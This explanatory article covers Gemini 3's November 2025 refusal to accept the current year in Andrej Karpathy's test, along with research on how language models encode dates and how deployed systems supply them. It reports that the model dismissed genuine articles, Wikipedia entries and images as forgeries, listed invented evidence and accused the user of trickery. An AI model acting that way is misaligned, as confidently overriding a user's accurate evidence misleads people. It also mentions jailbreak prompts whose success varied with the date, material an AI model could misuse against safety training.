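# Gemini 3's refusal to believe the current date

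## What Gemini 3 said in November 2025

Google released the first model in its Gemini 3 family of large language models on 18 November 2025. The day before, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model and could not convince it that the year was 2025. It said the articles and pictures he showed it were fake, and it changed its answer only after he turned on its web search tool. Karpathy described the exchange on X as the most amusing part of his test, and news sites reported it within days.

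Language models have no clock. A model has only its training text, which stops at some date, and whatever the developer, the user or a tool provides during a conversation. People usually ask it questions months after that date, so it has to take the current date from the conversation or guess it. A user told Gemini 3 the year and repeatedly gave it evidence, including documents, but it did not change its guess.

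### The model and its cutoff

The first and largest stage of building a model like Gemini 3 is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the collection for Gemini 3 Pro, the first version released, included public web documents, code, images, audio and video. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For Gemini 3 Pro, this stage used example instructions, records of which answers people preferred, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever scored well.

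A model's training cutoff, also called its knowledge cutoff, is the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro in the model card, the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* and a later summary of the training data (Google, 2026). Karpathy was therefore talking to a model whose knowledge ended more than nine months before the conversation.

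For anything newer, Google refers developers to Grounding with Google Search, a tool that lets the model search the web and read the results. Google says it connects a Gemini model to live public web content, so the model can give answers from beyond its cutoff and cite sources. The tool is optional for developers and easy to leave off by mistake. In the guide's code examples, the programmer lists it by name in the request. If a request includes no tools, the model has only its training and the conversation to work from.

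The developer or provider usually places text called a system prompt before the conversation. Users often can't see this prompt, and it often contains the date. Karpathy came to suspect that his copy of the model had been given an old date.

Gemini 3 was a strong model when this happened. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it as the company's most intelligent model yet and wrote that AI had gone in two years from reading text and images to "reading the room". Google put it into the Gemini app, its developer products and, for the first time on a launch day, its search engine. In the announcement, Google reported a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual accuracy, and called it state of the art. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page in that research group's index of AI capabilities, ranks the model first of the 147 tracked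 at its release, though it has since fallen to 59th of 248.

Google also promised less sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. A more sycophantic model would probably have correctly conceded the year immediately. Google's work against sycophancy may have contributed to what happened to Karpathy, but this is a guess that nobody has tested.

### The exchange of 17 November

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla before founding Eureka Labs, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). He had early access to Gemini 3 and wrote in a post that he had played with the model "yesterday". Blockchain.News' *Gemini 3 Early Access Review* (2025) dates the post to 18 November, which puts the conversation on the 17th.

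The dispute over the date was a minor part of what Karpathy wrote. He began with a warning about public benchmarks, which he thinks developers can game and feel pressure to, and he advised people to talk to the models themselves. His first impression of Gemini 3 was good. He liked its personality, writing, coding and humour, and called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM", so he wasn't telling the story as a complaint.

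When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it rejected this and, in his words, "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it" or playing an elaborate joke. He then gave it images and articles from after its training data ended, but it "kept insisting it was all fake".

Gemini 3 gave reasons for its refusals. It accused Karpathy of using generative AI "to defeat its challenges", which suggests that it had been setting him tests and he had been passing them, although he did not say so explicitly. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails and argued that they showed the images were AI-generated too.

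A model with a January 2025 cutoff cannot determine unaided that it is November, so "2024" or "early 2025" would be an understandable first reply. But Gemini 3 went beyond getting the date wrong by citing specific, checkable-sounding details as evidence that real Wikipedia entries were forged. A user less certain of the right answer than Karpathy was of the current year might have found this evidence persuasive.

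Karpathy later noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and had what he called "a shocking realization that I must have been right all along".

Karpathy posted a screenshot of the reversal, and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes from it. "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong," the model wrote. It went back over the articles and images it had dismissed as AI-generated, thanked Karpathy for "this 'early access' to reality" and apologised for "gaslighting" him. Storyboard18 adds that it also commented on the year's news, including chipmaker Nvidia's $4.54 trillion valuation and the Philadelphia Eagles' win over the Kansas City Chiefs. The Eagles won that Super Bowl in February 2025, after the model's training cutoff, so it almost certainly got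 the result from its search, not its training.

Karpathy had already been showing the model articles and web pages, which are also what a search returns. The obvious difference is that he had supplied those documents as a user, while the search results came from a tool the model had called. The search may also have returned more material at once, or more consistent material. Without the text of the conversation, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

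In the screenshot, Gemini 3 explained that its pre-training data, which it called its "memories", "clearly ended in 2024", and that it had been convinced it was in the past until it connected to the live web. This is roughly right, since a cutoff in January 2025 leaves at most a few weeks of that year in the data. But a language model cannot look up a record of its own training. Its later explanation of the error is also generated text, plausible in this case but no more authoritative than an informed outsider's guess.

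The reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, might be better evidence. Gemini 3 Pro writes one by default. Google shows users a summary of it, and says that the version developers must pass back to keep the model's reasoning going between requests is encrypted. The quotations that reached the press come from the model's replies. A trace from earlier in the argument could have shown whether the model ever considered that it was out of date before it settled on forgery as the explanation.

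### Karpathy's caveat and the press reports

Karpathy added in brackets near the start of the story, "I think I was given some earlier version with a stale system prompt". The model may have been an earlier build than the one Google released the next day, and its system prompt may have been out of date, in which case the prompt could have contained the wrong date or none. If either is true, the conversation is weaker evidence about the product the public received.

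The Hans India, Storyboard18 and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* all leave out the qualification. They report that the search tool was off and that the training data had ended, which looks like a complete explanation, so readers have no reason to wonder which version Karpathy was using. The qualification should not be given too much weight, though, because Karpathy wrote "I think", Google has not publicly confirmed either guess, and users of the released model soon reported similar doubts about the date.

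The reports also add to what Karpathy wrote. All three describe the model as placing itself in 2024 or having data that ends there. Karpathy wrote only that the model would not accept that it was 2025, and the earlier year comes from the model's own words in the screenshot. Digital Watch says the model accused Karpathy of gaslighting. His post does mention an accusation of trickery, but in the one quoted use of "gaslighting", the model is apologizing for its own conduct. Digital Watch also reports what "experts note" and "observers emphasise" about the limits of language models, without naming any expert or observer.

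The episode became known for the phrase "temporal shock", meaning the jolt of discovering that the date is later than one thought. Storyboard18 presents it as Karpathy's description of the model's state after the search, but Karpathy's post says "shocking realization" and doesn't mention temporal shock. The phrase may come from another message in the thread or from the model's output in a screenshot, since it would fit with the wording "my internal clock".

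Storyboard18 also credits Karpathy with adding that an AI system does not actually experience emotion, however shocked it may appear. That remark is not in the post either. It reads like a reporter's clarification misattributed to Karpathy, though it too could come from another message in the thread. The point is a fair warning about the coverage, in which The Hans India found "utter embarrassment" and "humility" in the model's reply. Those words describe how the sentences sound. Karpathy's "refused to believe" is similar shorthand for what the model wrote and how it then treated the evidence, and it need not imply that the model has a mind.

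The term "model smell" is Karpathy's own. Storyboard18 explains it as a play on "code smell", a programmers' term for subtle signs that something is wrong with a piece of software. Karpathy seems to have meant something wider, a model's general character, which can be good or bad. He wrote that one gets the best sense of it in unintended moments, when one is "off the hiking trails and somewhere in the generalization jungle". The trails are presumably the situations the developers had in mind, and the jungle is everything else, where the model has to stretch what it learned. A user arguing about the year with the search tool off is one of those unplanned situations.

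Other people on X described how they had tried to convince language models of plain facts, such as who held political office. According to Storyboard18, one of them theorized that when missing tools conflict with the system prompt, a model behaves like a detective improvising its way through reality. This describes Karpathy's exchange fairly well, but testing it as an explanation would require the text of the system prompt, which nobody outside Google appears to have seen.

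The public evidence consists of Karpathy's account and the screenshot material he chose to post. No full log has surfaced, and he did not give the exact wording of his messages, the number of turns, the articles he used or the version of the model. There is little reason to doubt him, and the screenshot supports the ending, but his summary is the only source for the middle, where the model argues about Wikipedia and thumbnails. A single conversation also can't show how often this happens. Google recommends running Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at that setting the same messages can lead to different replies, so another tester might have convinced the model in two turns.

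None of the three press reports includes a comment from Google. In the model card, Google DeepMind lists hallucinations (confident false statements), occasional slowness and the January 2025 cutoff as known limitations, and names "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of the main risks. A long argument about the date could count as such degradation, but the card contains nothing about a model denying the date or calling genuine documents fake.

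No one can now repeat the test on the same public model. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives 26 March 2026 as the preview's discontinuation date, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* lists it as shut down. The earlier build that Karpathy suspected he had, if there was one, was never released to the public.

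## How training gives a model a sense of the current year

Without a search tool or a date in its prompt, a model can infer the current year only from its training. Pre-training text contains many sentences that put earlier years in the past tense and later ones in the present or future. Post-training adds example answers, some of which mention a year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that a model forms two notions of the current year from this material. The two usually agree, but changing one mostly leaves the other unchanged. The paper cites Karpathy's exchange as a case of a flawed notion of the date causing trouble.

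### The associative year and the declarative year

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the Stanford team used this to read a year from a model's grammar. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of *was* and *were* with that of *is*, *are* and *will*, then repeated this for other years. In their main comparison of 13 models, these five words took over 90% of the probability on average. Write p_y(past) for the combined probability of the two past forms after "In y there", and p_y(future) for that of the other three. The associative current year is then the first year y in the range for which

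p_y(past) < p_y(future).

Present and future count as one category because English often uses the same verb form for both. "In 2025 there is" can begin a sentence about the present or one about the future, such as "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

OLMo 2 is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI publishes both its training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, has a cutoff of December 2023. After "In 1960 there", the model gives past-tense forms a higher probability than present and future forms, and it does the same for every later year up to 2022. At 2023 the present and future forms become more likely, so the model's associative year, which is measured without asking it for the date, is 2023.

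The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, took the model's most probable year for each, and rounded the average to a whole year. Models that have only been pre-trained are poor at answering questions, so the researchers gave them sentences to finish, such as "Today, the year is". They gave post-trained models questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The post-trained OLMo 2 1B gave 2023 all ten times, so its declarative year is also 2023.

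The 13 models in the main comparison were base models, which had gone through pre-training only. Their associative years differed from the known cutoffs by 0.85 years on average. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error slightly, to 0.75 years, although the estimate for OLMo 2 7B was then January 2029, five years late. An older method from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which looks for the version of a text that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

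Of the 13 models, eight switched tense one or two years before the year of their cutoff, four switched in that year, and one switched a year after it.

### Where each year comes from

Because OLMo 2's training data is public, the team could search it for the source of the associative year. The model was pre-trained first on a large general web collection, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. In samples of each, the researchers counted how often a past or present verb follows the exact words "In [year] there" and, more loosely, how often each year and tense appear in the same sentence. They then calculated an associative year from each set of counts, treating the counts as a very simple language model.

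| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The models' associative year shifted when their training text did. It held steady within each stage and persisted through post-training, though this evidence covers only two stages of one family of models. A model's grammar seems to roughly reflect the makeup of the text it was trained on.

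OLMo 2 1B acquired its declarative year differently, during supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example questions and answers. Before this step, its ten replies averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. Afterwards, all ten replies were 2023, and the probability had risen to 60%. 2023 is also the most frequently mentioned year in the fine-tuning data. Later steps of post-training changed little.

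Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the examples contain dates. To separate these explanations, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. In one run they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. Whenever the resulting model gave a year, it still gave the same one, but that year was 2021, with a probability of 19%. A control model fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023, with a probability of 47.5%.

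Eight further runs used the same examples, with the years in them shifted by a fixed amount in each run, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the shifted year as their declarative year, including one that gave 2223, and the eighth missed by one year. So a model learns from fine-tuning to commit to a year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which. A developer who reused old example conversations could therefore end up with a new model that gives an outdated year.

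The associative year was harder to move. It matched its target exactly in one run, where the data pointed to 2029, and came within a year of it in the run for 2041. It stayed at 2020 when the data was shifted back to 1988, and was 2022 when the data was shifted to 2223.

### Two pathways inside the model

The researchers also intervened on OLMo 2 7B while it was making predictions. A model processes text in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. For the associative task, they found a single direction in these activations that encodes the link between year and tense. It appears in the activations for the last piece of the written year, from layer 4 to layer 22. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the predicted verb changed to match the copied year.

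Several checks suggest that the direction is real. A randomly chosen direction had no such effect, and the search found nothing in a model with random weights. Copying from phrases without a number, such as "In summary there", mostly failed. Copying from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked in the early layers but not in the late ones. The model therefore appears to treat any number that looks like a year as a year in its early layers, and to separate dates from other numbers only in later ones.

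For the declarative task, the researchers switched off parts of the model at a single word, five layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. The parts that mattered differed between prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and the most influential word was often the first one in the prompt. When they used the same procedure on the associative task, the most influential word was the year itself.

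This evidence is weaker than the training runs because it comes from one model, and a common pathway for the declarative year may exist even though none was found. Still, it fits with the model having two separate senses of the year, one that pre-training builds up from an enormous number of sentences and another that fine-tuning adds at the end.

### Attempts to change the year

Many developers put the date in the system prompt to update a model's sense of the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the sentence "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned one version of OLMo 2 1B with a similar sentence giving 2023, so that it was used to seeing a date there. This version gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched the stated year in only 1.7%.

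A version without that preparation scored 50.7% and 1.4%. In both versions, the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever the prompt stated. The 1.7% is six years out of 351, and all six must be in that range, close to the year the model's grammar already implied.

A model in this state could correctly give the year as 2026 at the start of a reply, then write about 2025 as if it were still in the future.

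The team then tried the same prompts on larger and newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 3, a family with public weights. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
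| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These results are less consistent than the OLMo 2 1B figures. Model size didn't predict the results, since Gemma 3 12B adopted the stated year almost every time and the larger 27B version did so less than a third of the time. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year shifted more often than the declarative one. Both years didn't shift reliably together in any of the models.

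The low declarative scores may also look worse than they are. The declarative year is an average over ten prompts, so if the target is 1950 and nine replies give 1950 but one gives 2024, the average is 1957 and the model fails. Most of the targets were also decades away from the models' cutoffs. A user who tells a model that the year is one later than its estimate is asking for a much smaller adjustment.

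Weight editing, which directly changes a small set of a model's weights to alter one fact or association, could change the declarative year and the associative year separately. Edits to the declarative year produced all eight target years that the researchers tried, from 1988 to 2223, and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Edits to the associative year produced five of the eight targets exactly and came within six years of the other three. When asked for the date, the models with an edited associative year still gave 2022 or 2023. The researchers report each edit only by itself, so whether both would hold in one model remains unknown.

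Research on financial forecasting has found a similar gap between what a model states and what it has stored. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict past prices, interest rates and economic figures, sometimes telling them to answer as if it were the month before. With that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome in 1% of its answers, down from 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model labelled its answers, but the model still used its knowledge of later events.

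### What can be inferred about Gemini 3

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only models with public weights, which excludes Gemini 3. Any conclusion about Gemini 3 is therefore an inference from other models, most of them far smaller.

If Gemini 3 resembles the 13 base models, its associative year should be close to its January 2025 cutoff, and 2024 is at least as likely as 2025 because those models lean towards early years. That fits its reply to Karpathy that its data "clearly ended in 2024". Its declarative year is harder to guess because it depends on the dates in Google's post-training examples, which Google has not published.

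This evidence makes the refusal itself more puzzling, because the declarative year should be the easy one to change, yet Karpathy could not get the model to accept 2025 even in words. But the experiments put the year in the system prompt, with nothing contradicting it, while Karpathy gave it as a user, possibly against a system prompt with an older date. If his suspicion about a stale prompt was right, the model may have followed its prompt as the fine-tuned OLMo 2 did. If the prompt had no date, the study offers no particular reason for the model to resist. The study also doesn't cover how a model responds to news articles and photographs, so it cannot explain the accusations of forgery.

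### Why a model may place its cutoff too early

Models probably lean towards early years because people go on writing about a month for years after it ends. The US election of November 2020 produced a burst of news that week, then analyses, court rulings, books, revisions to Wikipedia and many passing mentions. A dataset collected up to January 2025 would contain more than four years of writing about that election, but only about two months of writing about the one in November 2024. Any training dataset therefore contains less text about the months just before its cutoff than will eventually be written, and gives the model little evidence that those months took place.

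Nobody appears to have measured this effect by itself, but the OLMo 2 data are consistent with it. The model's cutoff is the end of 2023, but the year that most often follows "In" is 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked OLMo 2 models for the latest holder of 18 titles that change hands, such as the host of the Summer Olympics or the US president. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the holder as of the cutoff in only 4% of cases, and a real but outdated one in 81%. Most text about the "most recent" Olympics was written before later Games took place.

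Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a tutorial for users of its Claude models, describes model knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche". *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable world events, reports lower accuracy and more refusals in its final period, 2023 to 2025. But that period extends past the models' cutoffs, so the results can't distinguish thin coverage from no coverage.

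Newly collected training data also contains old text, which adds to the problem. Cheng and colleagues gathered monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various open models predicted each version. They took the best-predicted month as a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama's effective cutoff was mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

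The researchers then searched the training data for the reason. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from before 2023. Much of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because even a new crawl picks up many old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The filters developers use to remove duplicates had missed copies that differed only slightly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adds in its account of the study that a model may therefore treat outdated information about a topic as current.

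Two results in *Dated Data* limit the conclusion. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of text, exactly matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, because the makers of the Pile had deliberately included that copy three times. The effective cutoffs also agreed with the stated ones for *New York Times* articles, which do not change after publication. The paper is from 2024 and its models have cutoffs no later than 2023, so it is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how large it is today.

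More recently, Jia (2026) tested commercial models in *HindsightBench* by giving them only a month and asking whether the market had risen or fallen, then looking for the month at which recall collapsed. Seven models had both usable results and an official cutoff. Recall ended before the cutoff in five, at the cutoff in one, and a month after it in one, which Jia considers within the margin of error. In both versions of Gemini 2.5, the generation before Gemini 3, recall ended seven to eight months before Google's stated cutoff of January 2025.

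Daniel Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a model's real knowledge cutoff may be up to a few months later than its maker reports.

All of this concerns what a model can recall. What it states about its own cutoff is another matter, and there the errors are larger. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models for their cutoffs and also tested them on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, looking for sudden drops in the quality of the answers. Some models had more than one drop, perhaps because their makers had added newer data in separate stages. These are some of their results:

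| Model | Maker's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
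| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

The full list has 23 models whose makers give a cutoff. The date in the model's output was earlier than the maker's for 17 models, the same for six, and later for none. If the errors were random, some of the dates should have been later.

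Thin coverage can explain a gap of some months, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS's gap of nearly three years. GPT-OSS may have learned the date September 2021 from online text, much of which repeats it as the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Text about language models lags behind events just as other text does, so what a new model's training data says about language models describes older ones.

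Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own cutoff as July 2024, six months before Google's date. That is close to the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured in June, and to the point in May or June that follows from Jia's figures. The model's answer was therefore a fairly good estimate of where its usable knowledge ended, though not of what Google had collected. However, the model declined 99% of the questions about events after June 2024. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions beyond a certain date even if it has read about them, so some of the apparent gap may be learned caution. Jia's test worked differently and still found a similar date, which makes a real lack of knowledge more likely.

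None of these studies includes Gemini 3. Google gives it the same January 2025 cutoff as Gemini 2.5. If its knowledge becomes sparse at a similar point, the model Karpathy was talking to had little reliable knowledge of the previous 17 months.

Models did better in the newest measurements. In the autumn of 2026, Qian and colleagues asked four models for their cutoffs. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 gave their makers' dates exactly, and GPT-5 gave October 2024 where OpenAI states September. DeepSeek V3.2 has no published cutoff to compare. The sample is too small to overturn the longer list, in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were also right. The main new evidence is GPT-5's answer, which shows that a developer can get a model to state its cutoff almost correctly.

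A model can report its cutoff correctly and still lack good knowledge up to that date. By Qian and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.3's knowledge of financial figures declined after mid-2021, more than two years before the cutoff it correctly reported. Pęzik and colleagues tested it on news events and found the last drop in its knowledge in September 2023. The earlier decline for financial figures is not surprising, because exact monthly prices appear in far less text than major news does.

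### The dates that models invent

Programmers often need a sample date in their code, and a model that lacks today's date has to make one up. In December 2026, the blogger Iain counted these made-up dates in about half a million answers from LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models (*Why is 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z in 138,000 GitHub files?*, 2026). The count left out any timestamp that the user had typed.

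Most of the models that invented timestamps used a particular one repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 chose 27 October 2023 at 10:30 in 21 of 75 cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to use 26 October 2023 at 10:00, and Grok 3 repeatedly used the start of October 2023. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes wrote 15 January 2024 at 10:30, although Iain found only four examples in the main set of 2025 chats. The coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, which receive the date, used the correct one in every example when Iain tried them on 5 December 2026.

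Gemini 2.5 could have used any sample date, and the one it used most often falls more than 14 months before its cutoff. The other measurements also err towards earlier dates. The count is only suggestive, because a programmer who knows the current year might still type an old sample date.

These invented timestamps also end up in public code. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has about 138,000 files containing the January 2024 timestamp, according to its own search estimate. Timestamps for the same minute on nearby days each appear in a few hundred to a few thousand files. In the 180 files whose history Iain traced, nobody had added the January 2024 line before January 2025. Developers who train models on this code will be giving them text from 2025 and 2026 that is dated 2024. This may have little effect on the associative year, since a bare timestamp has no verb.

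## How a deployed model is told the date

A model's weights stay fixed after release, so its estimate of the year from training falls further behind every month. Software usually makes up for this by adding the current date to the system prompt.

### From the server's clock to the prompt

A model receives a conversation as one long text. A chat template, which is code that ships with the model, assembles this text from the separate messages and often adds lines at the top. In many templates, one of those lines gives the date, such as "14 Jul 2026", which the template takes from the server's clock when a request arrives. The model processes the date the same way as the rest of the prompt.

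*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines six open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI whose templates all insert a date. Five of the templates take the date from the clock. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 gives it as 26 July 2024 unless the software running the model supplies another. Anyone who runs Llama 3.1 today without changing this default gives the model a date more than two years old.

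Templates that read the clock can also supply the wrong date or no date. Llama 3.2's template uses 26 July 2024 if it runs with an old version of a common software library. Zahran and colleagues found that date in a public leaderboard's prompts for tests run on 27 September 2024. The templates for the IBM and Mistral models put the date in a default system prompt, so a developer who writes a new system prompt removes it, perhaps without noticing.

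All six of these models insert a date, so they can't show how common the practice is. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, some of which have no date in their templates. The companies that host such models can still add one. Alibaba's Qwen3 has no date in its template, but when the researchers reached it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, it correctly gave the date as 10 July 2026. The researchers had left the system prompt empty and the model had no tools or internet access, so the provider must have inserted the date. OpenAI also inserts a date for GPT-5.1.

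Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the prompt for Claude Opus 4, in which the words "The current date is" are followed by a slot that the server fills. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial copy of a later prompt posted by elvec1o, the slot is filled with Friday, April 17, 2026. Anthropic uses these prompts only in its own apps, so developers who connect their own software to Claude through the API have to supply the date themselves.

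Google's products differed in a similar way before Gemini 3. In June 2025, the developer tanaikech asked Gemini models for the date and reported the results in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*. The Gemini web app gave the right date, but the API and Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out models, did not. The API also answered correctly once tanaikech included the current time in the prompt.

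### Effects on answers that have nothing to do with the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave their nine models the same test questions and changed only the date, using different dates throughout 2024. None of the questions depended on the date. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 14 percentage points higher under its best date than under its worst. Across the nine models, the gap averaged almost 8 points on GSM8K and 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests.

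No single date gave better scores overall. A date that raised a model's score on one multiple-choice test was about as likely to lower it on another, so the date seems to act as noise. On these tests, models with no date in the prompt scored within the same range as models with one. Changing a few characters in the prompt slightly changes the probability of every word that follows, which can change the answer when two answers are about equally likely. In a long calculation, one different word near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning.

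The fourteen-point gap is between the most sensitive model's highest and lowest scores across a whole year of dates. Scores on two ordinary dates differ much less. When Zahran and colleagues switched between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by about two points. The date also affected safety tests. Of 786 prompts that had got past Llama 3.2 3B's safety training under one date, between 15% and 32% failed to do so when rerun under other plausible dates.

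None of this shows whether a model accepts the date it reads. Dates far from the present are more informative, because some models objected to them. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that changed each model's output most. When told that the date was 17 January 3846, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on a multiple-choice test, mostly because it refused to answer. One reply gave the cutoff as December 2023 and the year as 3846. Llama 3.2 3B, told that it was 1 July 1963, objected that this was "not a valid date" because it came before the birth of the computer.

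Both Llama templates print the model's cutoff directly above the date. When the researchers changed the cutoff in Llama 3.2 3B's prompt to 1900, most of the loss under dates in 1941 and 1963 disappeared. The stated cutoff therefore affected how the model treated the date, although changing it to the year 3000 also removed some of the loss. The other four models didn't refuse when given strange dates on these tests. The refusals almost vanished under dates from 2024 to 2026, so an ordinary current date was not enough to make any of these fairly small models treat the date as suspect.

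### What "a stale system prompt" could mean

Karpathy suspected that his copy of Gemini 3 had a stale system prompt. He did not explain the phrase, which could describe at least three faults.

| Fault in the prompt | What the model would probably do |
|---|---|
| No date | Fall back on the year suggested by its training, around 2024, with no written date to set against Karpathy's |
| An old date | Give that date consistently when asked, and treat "2025" as a contradiction of its instructions |
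| Old instructions | Behave oddly on other subjects as well, in ways that depend on the instructions |

A missing date is perhaps the most ordinary of these faults. Karpathy did not say which site or app he was using, but he had to turn on search himself, as users of Google AI Studio do, and tanaikech had found no date there five months earlier. The model later attributed its mistake to its pre-training "memories", and the parts of its explanation reported in the press don't mention a date in its instructions, which also suggests that the date was missing. But a missing date would not explain why the model kept refusing to believe the correct one.

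An old date in the system prompt would better explain why the model kept rejecting the correct one. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages, so a 2024 date there could have made Karpathy's claim look like an attempt to override it. It is less clear why the model would then have accepted search results that contradicted the system prompt. It may have given its search tool more weight than the user.

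Old instructions could explain the accusations. A prompt written for internal testing might have included a warning about people trying to trick the model, or described the session as a series of challenges. This is speculation, but Karpathy reported that the model accused him of trying "to defeat its challenges". With such instructions, the model might have rejected the year even if the prompt had given it correctly.

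The model's refusal to believe the date may also have had little to do with the prompt. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the released model, reports that Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, used it with a system prompt that correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model still treated that date as in the future, according to the summary of its reasoning.

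The first few lines of the text that reached Karpathy's model would probably settle the question, but neither he nor Google has published them. Asking a model to recite its system prompt is not a reliable substitute, because the model can make one up.

Published prompts don't always help either. Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison questioned Claude about its prompt and concluded that crucial parts are unpublished, including text added for features such as memory and web search. Researchers rarely record the date themselves. Zahran and colleagues checked 16 papers that used models with automatic dates, and none gave the date in the prompts.

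### Google's guidance for Gemini 3

Google advises developers on how to tell Gemini 3 Flash the date. This is a different model from the one Karpathy used, and is faster and lighter than Gemini 3 Pro. In *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese version of its prompt design guide, Google recommends a system prompt for questions that need current information. It includes an instruction that the model "MUST follow the provided current time (date and year)" when it writes search queries. The instruction ends with "Remember it is 2026 this year."

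On 21 December 2025, *Gemini 3 プロンプトエンジニアリングガイド* (2025), a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita, quoted the line, also for Flash, as "Remember it is 2025 this year". So Google has updated the year since, and will have to do so again in January. A developer who copied the line in December 2025 and left it unchanged would have been giving the model the wrong year from 1 January, possibly right next to the correct date. Tabbit's *Google Official Structured Prompting Agent Workflow*, an unofficial copy of the advice, tells developers to have their software fill in the year each time it runs.

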